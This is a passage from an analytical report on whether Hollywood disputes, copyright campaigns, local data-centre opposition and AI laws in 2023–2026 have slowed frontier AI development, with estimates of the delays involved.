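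These contracts, which ran until mid-2026, bound the studios and streaming services that signed them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not parties. Amazon and Apple, which both develop AI models, were bound through their studios, but the contracts governed the making of films and series. The writers and studios could not agree on whether studios may train AI on scripts, so the writers' union reserved the right to argue that they may not.

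The strikes therefore changed how some customers can use AI, but did not change any lab's products, release dates or training. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July 2023, during the writers' strike. The contracts may have reduced what studios would pay for AI tools, but film production is a small market compared with software. The contracts' consent rule later became a standard that the actors' union could cite to a lab.

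### The launch of Sora 2

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 with a new video model, Sora 2. Users typed a description and got a short video, in which they could appear themselves. OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies that their characters could appear unless they opted out. Jin and Toonkel (2026) report in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* that before the launch, some OpenAI employees feared a social app built around engagement would hurt the company's brand and others worried about safety.

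On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, closer to an opt-in system, and promised to share revenue with those who took part. Three days later the Motion Picture Association said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not that of the big studios it represents. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in mid-October after his estate complained. It restricted videos of such public figures only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). On 20 October OpenAI announced tighter limits on copying voices and faces, jointly with SAG-AFTRA, two talent agencies and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness had appeared without his consent.

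The objectors got OpenAI to change its product within days. The change took little work, because a filter can block a character without retraining the model. The app stayed available throughout and reached the top of Apple's App Store.

The new rules also gave rights holders something to sell. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licence fee. The day before the announcement, Disney sent Google a letter accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale", Jin and Toonkel report. A studio that can refuse one lab and license another can shift business between them without slowing either. Its interests also differ from those of actors and writers, who may object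 to AI video even when the studio has been paid.

### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. Within days, an AI-generated clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread around the world. The Motion Picture Association demanded that ByteDance stop, and Disney and Paramount sent legal threats. On 16 February, ByteDance promised stronger safeguards.

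In mid-March the press reported that the copyright disputes had led ByteDance to suspend a worldwide launch planned for that month. Later in March the company began adding the model to CapCut, its video editor, in several countries in Asia and Latin America, with blocks on real faces and protected characters. The initial rollout did not include the United States.

The studios' threats coincided with a release delay, which lasted only weeks in some countries. ByteDance had announced no other reason for the delay, and the safeguards it added match the studios' complaints, so the threats are the most likely cause. But Seedance 2.0 was already finished, and customers in China could use it throughout. ByteDance also released a new version of Doubao, its general-purpose language model, in the same week as the first letters, so there is no sign that the dispute slowed the company's capability work.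 Studios could put pressure on ByteDance because it wants to sell in countries where they can sue. They would have much less power over a developer that served only China.

### The British fight over text and data mining

Text and data mining means using computers to analyse large collections of works, which usually involves copying them. Since 2014 British law has allowed this without the owner's permission, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the government proposed to allow it for any purpose, but it dropped the idea in early 2023 after musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected.

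A new government returned to the question in December 2024. Its preferred option was an exception that would let companies train AI on any work they could lawfully access, unless the owner had opted out. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of recordings of empty studios, and newspapers ran a shared front-page campaign. In the House of Lords, the film director Beeban Kidron proposed an amendment to make AI developers disclose which works they had used. The Lords backed versions of it several times, and the House of Commons rejected each one.

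The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, contains no such duty but required ministers to report on copyright and AI within nine months. By the government's count, 88% of those who answered its consultation through the online form wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's preferred option. People who felt strongly were more likely to reply, so these figures do not measure public opinion, but they made the proposal hard to defend. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence, leaving the law unchanged.

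Campaigners changed the British government's stated policy and blocked a proposed copyright exception for AI companies. They did not win a new restriction, and a lab can still train a model in the United States and sell it in Britain. Getty Images dropped the training claim from its London case against Stability AI because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. The exception might have persuaded some developers to train there, but they can already use much of the same material elsewhere, so its absence has probably not slowed frontier development measurably.

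### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March 2026, less than six months after launching the Sora app, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the planned closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the service that let other companies' software use the model. Disney's investment fell through, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) cites one source as saying that no money had changed hands.

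Weak demand is a better-supported reason for the closure than pressure from Hollywood. Jin and Toonkel report that users peaked at about a million soon after launch and then fell below 500,000. Downloads had dropped 45% by January, according to Axios. Altman had said at launch that OpenAI would discontinue the app if it did not satisfy users, and The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* describes the lack of traction as probably decisive.

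Sora also used chips that OpenAI wanted elsewhere. "We just are facing a lack of compute," its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC. Futurism's *Slopped Out* reports that before the closure, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had warned staff about "distracting side quests". Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that on the day of the closure, OpenAI retreated from handling purchases in its shopping product, which had not provoked Hollywood. This suggests that a wider change of strategy drove both decisions.

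The timing also counts against backlash as the main cause. By March, Disney, the most powerful rights holder, had become a partner, and OpenAI was weeks away from being able to license Sora to studios. Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement. A company trying to placate Hollywood would hardly have given its main ally there so little notice. Google and xAI also continued with AI video, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, although Google had received a legal threat from Disney in December.

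Backlash may still have contributed to OpenAI abandoning Sora. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* lists copyright trouble among the problems that made the app a liability, along with fears that low-quality videos would damage OpenAI's brand. The limits that rights holders won may also have made the app less fun, in which case the protests caused some of the drop in demand. But novelty apps often lose users quickly anyway, and the published figures don't show how much of the drop came from each cause. *To Build or Not to Build?* lists compute costs, changing priorities, customers' lack of interest and intellectual property among the reasons organisations abandon AI systems, and Sora had all four problems.

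### Where Sora's chips went

OpenAI's closure of Sora may have sped up capability work if Sora's chips went to language models. The clearest evidence of a slowdown is Jin and Toonkel's report that the Sora team was about to train a new model for video in ChatGPT when OpenAI worked out the cost and cancelled the run. Under this report's definition, that was cancelled capability work, but the video model would not have set records on general benchmarks.

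Most accounts say the freed chips were for products. OpenAI was about to finish a language model code-named Spud and needed computing power for the coding and business tools that would run on it, according to Jin and Toonkel. Altman described the aim more broadly, saying OpenAI had to concentrate its compute and product capacity on the "next generation of automated researchers" and companies, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. Automated researchers could speed up AI research, so some of the chips may have gone to capability work.

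Sora's closure came too late to help with Spud's pretraining. Axios reported that OpenAI had completed the model's initial development by the day it announced the closure. Spud was probably GPT-5.5, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described both as the product of about two years of research. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, three days before the Sora app was due to close. Any benefit from the chips that had run the app would have gone to later models.

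How large that gain could be depends on what Sora cost, and estimates differ widely. Jin and Toonkel's source said Sora was losing about $1 million a day. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI spent $15 million a day making videos. With a million daily users, that would be $15 per user per day, or $3 a video if everyone made the five free videos the app allowed each day. Spending could not have stayed that high after half the users left.

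The formula used earlier for the cost of copyright settlements also works in reverse:

time gained in years = ln((B + P) ÷ B) ÷ ln 15

B is the annual budget for research computing, and P is the amount moved into it. At $1 million a day, P is about $365 million. If OpenAI had a research computing budget of $20 billion and moved the full $365 million into it, the gain would be about two days in a year. At $15 million a day, the gain would be about a month. Both figures are upper limits under their assumptions, because OpenAI apparently wanted many of the chips for customers.

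Few of Sora's staff seem to have moved to language models. Their division had worked separately from OpenAI's core research team, and OpenAI assigned them to simulate the physical world for robotics. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left and founded a start-up with the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reports that the start-up plans to train its own video models.

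OpenAI has not published how it reassigned Sora's chips. An internal dashboard shows its researchers how many chips each group gets, and some were surprised at how many Sora had, given that video did not improve the language models. The dashboard's figures for the months after March would show how much of Sora's share went to research.

Withdrawing an image generator would free less computing capacity than withdrawing Sora. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that Sora belongs to a different branch of the technology, while ChatGPT's image generation uses the same architecture as the GPT models. OpenAI would therefore free the chips that make pictures for customers, but would have no large separate training programme to cancel. But image generation can still take chips from research. In spring 2025 users flooded ChatGPT with requests for pictures in the style of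 the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, a trend many artists condemned. Altman later said that OpenAI had borrowed computing capacity from research to meet the demand. If the artists had persuaded people to stop, OpenAI would have returned chips to capability work.

Abandoning video could also slow general progress in the long run. Some researchers think AI will need "world models", systems that learn how objects behave, and Axios notes that video is key to building them. Brockman believes text models will reach artificial general intelligence, but he conceded OpenAI could be missing something by concentrating on them. If he is wrong, cancelling the video run may have hurt OpenAI's progress more than the freed chips helped it.

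In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to Peebles and Katzenberg's start-up as a tool for professional film-makers, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026). The two sides had not settled the terms, including whether the start-up would get the model's weights. If the start-up pays for the computing, Sora could return without taking chips back from OpenAI's language models.

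## Data-centre opposition and AI laws

Writers and actors bargain with companies, which can turn them down. People who live near a planned data centre can instead ask a council to refuse permission, and voters can ask lawmakers to pass laws that apply to every lab. By December 2026, local campaigns had stopped or delayed many data centres, but no lab had said that an AI law had delayed a training run.

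### How a local campaign stops a site

A data centre needs land, electricity and water, and its developer often wants tax relief. Public bodies control much of this, so opponents can object at several points, most often zoning. Zoning rules set what owners may build on a site, and if they don't allow data centres there, the developer has to ask the council to change them. That usually means public hearings and a vote. A council can also adopt a moratorium, which suspends new applications while officials write rules.

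In Peculiar, a Missouri town of about 6,000 people, Diode Ventures proposed a data-centre campus worth about $1.5 billion. Residents campaigned against it, and in October 2024 the town's board voted to remove data centres from its permitted land uses. The vote took away the legal basis for building the campus, and the board did not have to prove that the project would do harm or negotiate over its size.

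*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* finds that success in disputes over AI is often partial or reversible. A later board in Peculiar could restore the old list, and the vote left the developer free to build elsewhere. The project was also small, at about 0.2% of the $725 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

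Later campaigns have targeted much larger sites, often through public votes. In November 2026, about 67% of voters in Piqua, Ohio, backed an amendment aimed at Meta's 1.4-gigawatt campus, and voters also recalled the mayor and two other commissioners (Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*). Voters in the city of Oregon, Ohio, capped data centres at 25 megawatts, far too little for a frontier training cluster.

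Some places now restrict data centres before a developer proposes one there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes an Arkansas county that adopted a moratorium until 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a project there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town across the state line.

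State officials control other permissions. Utilities and state regulators decide when a site can connect to the grid, and many developers avoid the wait by building their own gas plants. Those plants need air permits, which the governor's appointees often issue. State legislatures also grant the sales tax exemptions that many developers rely on. David Crowley, Wisconsin's governor-elect, wants to abolish his state's exemption, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*.

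### How many projects opponents have stopped

Three organisations track the effects of local opposition on data centres, using different definitions. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives at least 75 for January to March. The climate company Relae counts cancellations caused by community opposition. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts investments that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition.

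The table also uses the 2025 total from PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026), the second-quarter figures from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), and the value of Relae's cancellations from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Counted by | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
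|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | not given | about $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | not given | at least $260 billion |

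Heatmap's total includes about $130 billion for the third quarter, twice Relae's figure for the same months. Heatmap may have found more projects, or it may include some that opponents delayed but that failed for other reasons. Relae's list is stricter, but opposition may not have caused every cancellation on it. Local governments formally denied seven of its 16 projects and ended four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, and some of them may have done so because they could not get power or money.

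Heatmap News says that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so its investment total is probably too low. Adding Data Center Watch's quarterly figures together could count the same project twice, because a project delayed in one quarter may be blocked in the next.

### Stopped projects and the building boom

Heatmap's $260 billion is about 36% of the $725 billion the four companies plan to spend in 2026, but this comparison overstates the power of opposition. A cancelled project's value covers several years of spending rather than one, and some cancelled projects would never have been built even without opposition.

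Capacity is a better measure. Cleanview, which tracks data centres through satellite images, counts a project as started in the month its foundations and steel go up. By its count, developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, 28% less than in the second quarter but 55% more than a year earlier (Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026)). In October they started 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record. About 58 gigawatts are now under construction in the United States, and 65 gigawatts are operating.

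The third-quarter dip came while opposition was growing, but it is weak evidence that opposition was the cause, because a quarter's total can depend on a few very large buildings. Three buildings made up more than a third of October's total, and if their developers had started them a month earlier, the dip would have been about half as deep. But the number of buildings started also fell, from 96 to 65, which a few large projects cannot explain.

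Shortages, rather than protest, explain many data-centre delays. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports an estimate from the analysts Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the data centres planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled, mainly because developers could not get enough power or electrical equipment such as transformers. Borrowing has also become more expensive.

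These shortages reduce the effect of opposition. If transformers are scarce, a council that blocks one site frees transformers for another, and the country may still finish as much capacity that year. Opposition adds to the shortage only when it blocks the power supply, for example by stopping a gas plant, or when so many places refuse that developers run out of usable sites.

Demand for chips shows little sign of weakening. A reader commenting on Cleanview's analysis pointed out that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion between August and October, and argued that a company expecting a long slowdown would not have increased them that much.

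### Pauses across whole states

A statewide pause is harder to avoid than a local one because a developer cannot escape it by moving to the next county. In early 2026 legislators in 14 states proposed moratoria, and Maine fell one House vote short of adopting one. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later launched a year-long moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind.

Texas matters most because developers plan 88.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, more than a fifth of the national total. Governor Greg Abbott had promoted the state as a centre of AI development, but in August 2026 he paused new grid approvals and state permits and ordered an audit of projects. He widened the pause in September. The pause largely spares developers that already have approvals. In October the company Crusoe began work on a 450-megawatt building for Microsoft at its campus in Abilene.

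Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passed protections for Texans (Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*). Republicans still control the state Senate, so she will need a deal with them to pass those protections. The pause could last a long time if the two sides can't agree, or end quickly if the new rules are mild.

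Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a data-centre pause. These states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41% of the national pipeline, which implies a total of about 387 gigawatts. Developers started building 38 gigawatts in the past 12 months. At that rate the pipeline holds about ten years of construction, so many of the planned projects would not have been built soon even without a pause. The other states still hold about six years of work.

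Cleanview notes that the new governors promised pauses rather than bans, and that projects already under construction are less exposed. By its tally, the side that wanted to limit data centres won at least 36 of 41 local elections in November, but the projects directly affected total only 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, counting those with a reported size.

### Whether projects move

Developers can look for places with less opposition. Candidates who backed a moratorium lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama. KSL reports that Morgan Stanley expects new state rules to divide the country into areas open to data centres and areas closed to them. In October the developer Nscale began constructing a 720-megawatt building for Anthropic in West Virginia, where residents are more willing than most Americans to accept data centres. Some projects may leave the country. Google announced a $15 billion investment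 in Malaysia in the week of the election, although the timing was a coincidence.

None of this shows that cancelled projects have moved, because the trackers' totals count sites and don't include what developers did next. A developer that relocates loses the time it spent on permits and has to join a new queue for power, so a cancelled project that moves is delayed, perhaps by a year or more.

The pauses could affect some labs much more than others. OpenAI's entire planned pipeline is in states whose new governors backed a pause during the campaign. At its Project Jupiter site in New Mexico, builders have started most of the campus, but the air permit for the gas plants is still pending. The governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to issue an order on her first day that would last until the state adopts stronger protections. In Georgia, a county postponed its decision on OpenAI's 3.2-gigawatt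 Project Camellia on election night. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was exploring several projects in Texas.

If OpenAI loses capacity and Anthropic does not, Anthropic will gain ground, and the loss will delay frontier development by no more than OpenAI's lead, if it has one. OpenAI responded to the election by publishing new commitments to the communities where it builds, and asked lawmakers for clear rules.

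### What a year-long pause would do to the frontier

If all nine states stopped new construction for a year and no project moved elsewhere, developers would start about 16 gigawatts less than they otherwise would. A year from now the country would have about 145 gigawatts operating or under construction instead of 161, or 10% less. Most of the missing buildings would have opened around 2028, since a data centre takes one to two years to build. If the labs then have 10% less computing power, the formula used for copyright settlements gives a delay of ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 15 years, or about two weeks, provided effective compute still grows fifteenfold a year. If the growth of training compute slows by 2028 from fivefold a year to twofold, effective compute would grow only sixfold a year, and the delay would be three weeks.

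Many of the data centres now operating do ordinary cloud work. If none of them served AI, the pause would remove 16% of AI capacity instead of 10%, and the delay would be three and a half to five weeks. The delay could be shorter, because some projects would move and labs could protect their research by giving customers a smaller share of the chips. The loss of capacity would shrink once building resumed, unless other shortages had worsened during the missed year.

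A pause lasting several years would cause a larger loss each year if growth in compute depends on new sites and most states refuse them. However, most pledges say that the pause ends when new rules are in place. The opposition of 2026 therefore cannot explain any change in frontier development that year, though it might delay models in 2028 by a few weeks.

### AI laws in the states and in Europe

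Lawmakers can also regulate the labs directly. Most AI laws require companies to publish information or manage risks, and none of the main ones bars companies from training models before a set date.

**California.** SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The law could stop a training run only if a company had committed in its framework to stop and then broke that commitment. But companies write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 11 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's annualised rate of May 2026.

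Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that labs will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another that describes their actual practices. If he is right, a stricter internal policy creates no legal duty to stop.

California came closer to slowing training in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before they began training it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Even if enacted, it would probably have delayed only a company's first training run, while the company wrote the protocol.

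OpenAI has backed SB 315, a transparency bill in Illinois, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected the bill to delay its models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), so it could not have delayed anything in 2026. An earlier version would have barred companies from releasing, though not from training, models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

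**The European Union.** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models have to report serious incidents and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and restrict or recall a model in Europe.

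The provision closest to a limit on training is in a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed, while Meta refused. Each company sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, so a lab that wants to go ahead can choose one that lets it.

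European rules have affected where companies release products. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-processing model from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. This delayed the release in one region, but Meta still trained the model. The EU has since postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those duties mostly apply to companies that sell or use such systems, not to the training of frontier models.

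No lab cited any of these laws as a reason for a delay it announced in 2026. A law could still have contributed, for example if a company stopped a run partly because it would have had to report another incident. Nobody has produced evidence of this, and the security failures that the labs cited are enough to explain most of the stops.

### Washington after the November elections

The federal government has refused to slow AI development. In September 2026 President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. He has also said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", Tom's Hardware reports.

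On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

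The accord does not limit training. If an auditor found that a lab could not control its models, the lab's directors might have a reason to stop a run, but the lab would still decide. No company has linked a delay to the accord. Anthropic first disclosed its postponed pretraining in its share prospectus of 26 October, four weeks after the signing, but said the reason was to protect its model weights from theft.

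Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members take their seats in January. Some of the party's incoming House leaders want a national moratorium on new data centres, the Alabama Reflector reported. They would struggle to pass one. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 78% of the winning candidates for Congress favour some regulation or restriction, but only 16% support a ban or moratorium at any level of government. Among the winning Republicans, 3% do, so Congress is unlikely to reach the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto from Trump. Senator Bernie Sanders's promised bill to pause AI development faces the same obstacle.

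Amodei's proposals are more modest. He wants the law to require independently audited risk reports, testing before release and embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz supports all three but doubts they would be effective, because he cannot see how to write a reporting rule that xAI or Meta could not game. Even strictly enforced audits and tests would mostly delay releases. Amodei also backs three bills to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China, which would slow foreign developers but not American ones.

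States' ability to keep passing stricter laws depends partly on Congress. In 2025 some lawmakers tried to block state AI regulation without setting any federal rules. Amodei opposed this, and Lotz quotes his view that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". If Congress instead replaced state laws with weak federal rules, public pressure would have led to a law that left the labs with fewer obligations than before.

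### A legal waiting period

Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, which would directly affect the pace of development. A law would bind every American lab, unlike Anthropic's own 14-day wait, so none of them would fall behind another by complying.

The effect depends on how much of the research AI already does. If AI supplies half of a lab's progress in algorithms, and this help doubles in value each year, researchers who always have to use models 75 days older than the newest would get about 13% less help. Progress in algorithms would then slow by about 7%. Algorithms account for about two-fifths of a lab's overall progress, so the lab would lose about ten days of progress a year. The loss would grow as AI took over more of the work, which is why Lifland's forecast, in which AI takes over the work much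 faster, gives delays of months.

The AI Futures Project argues that even people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have little reason to object to its stricter nine-month wait, because on their view the rule would hardly slow anything. Under the rule, customers could have a model before the lab's own researchers were allowed to use it for AI research, the reverse of the present order.

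Enforcing a wait would be difficult. An auditor would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. Fixing a bug in the company's website would not count, but fixing one in its training software probably would. An exemption for safety research would give labs a reason to describe more of their work as safety research. A lab could also get around the word "significantly" by training a series of models, each with an improvement too small to reach the threshold.

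A regulator would also need to know when each model finished training. METR learned Anthropic's dates only approximately, and only through inside access. Embedded evaluators could record those dates, so the waiting period depends on the access that Amodei wants the same law to guarantee. The new majority in Congress cannot vote on such a law before January 2027, and Trump, who has promised not to stifle AI, would have to sign it.
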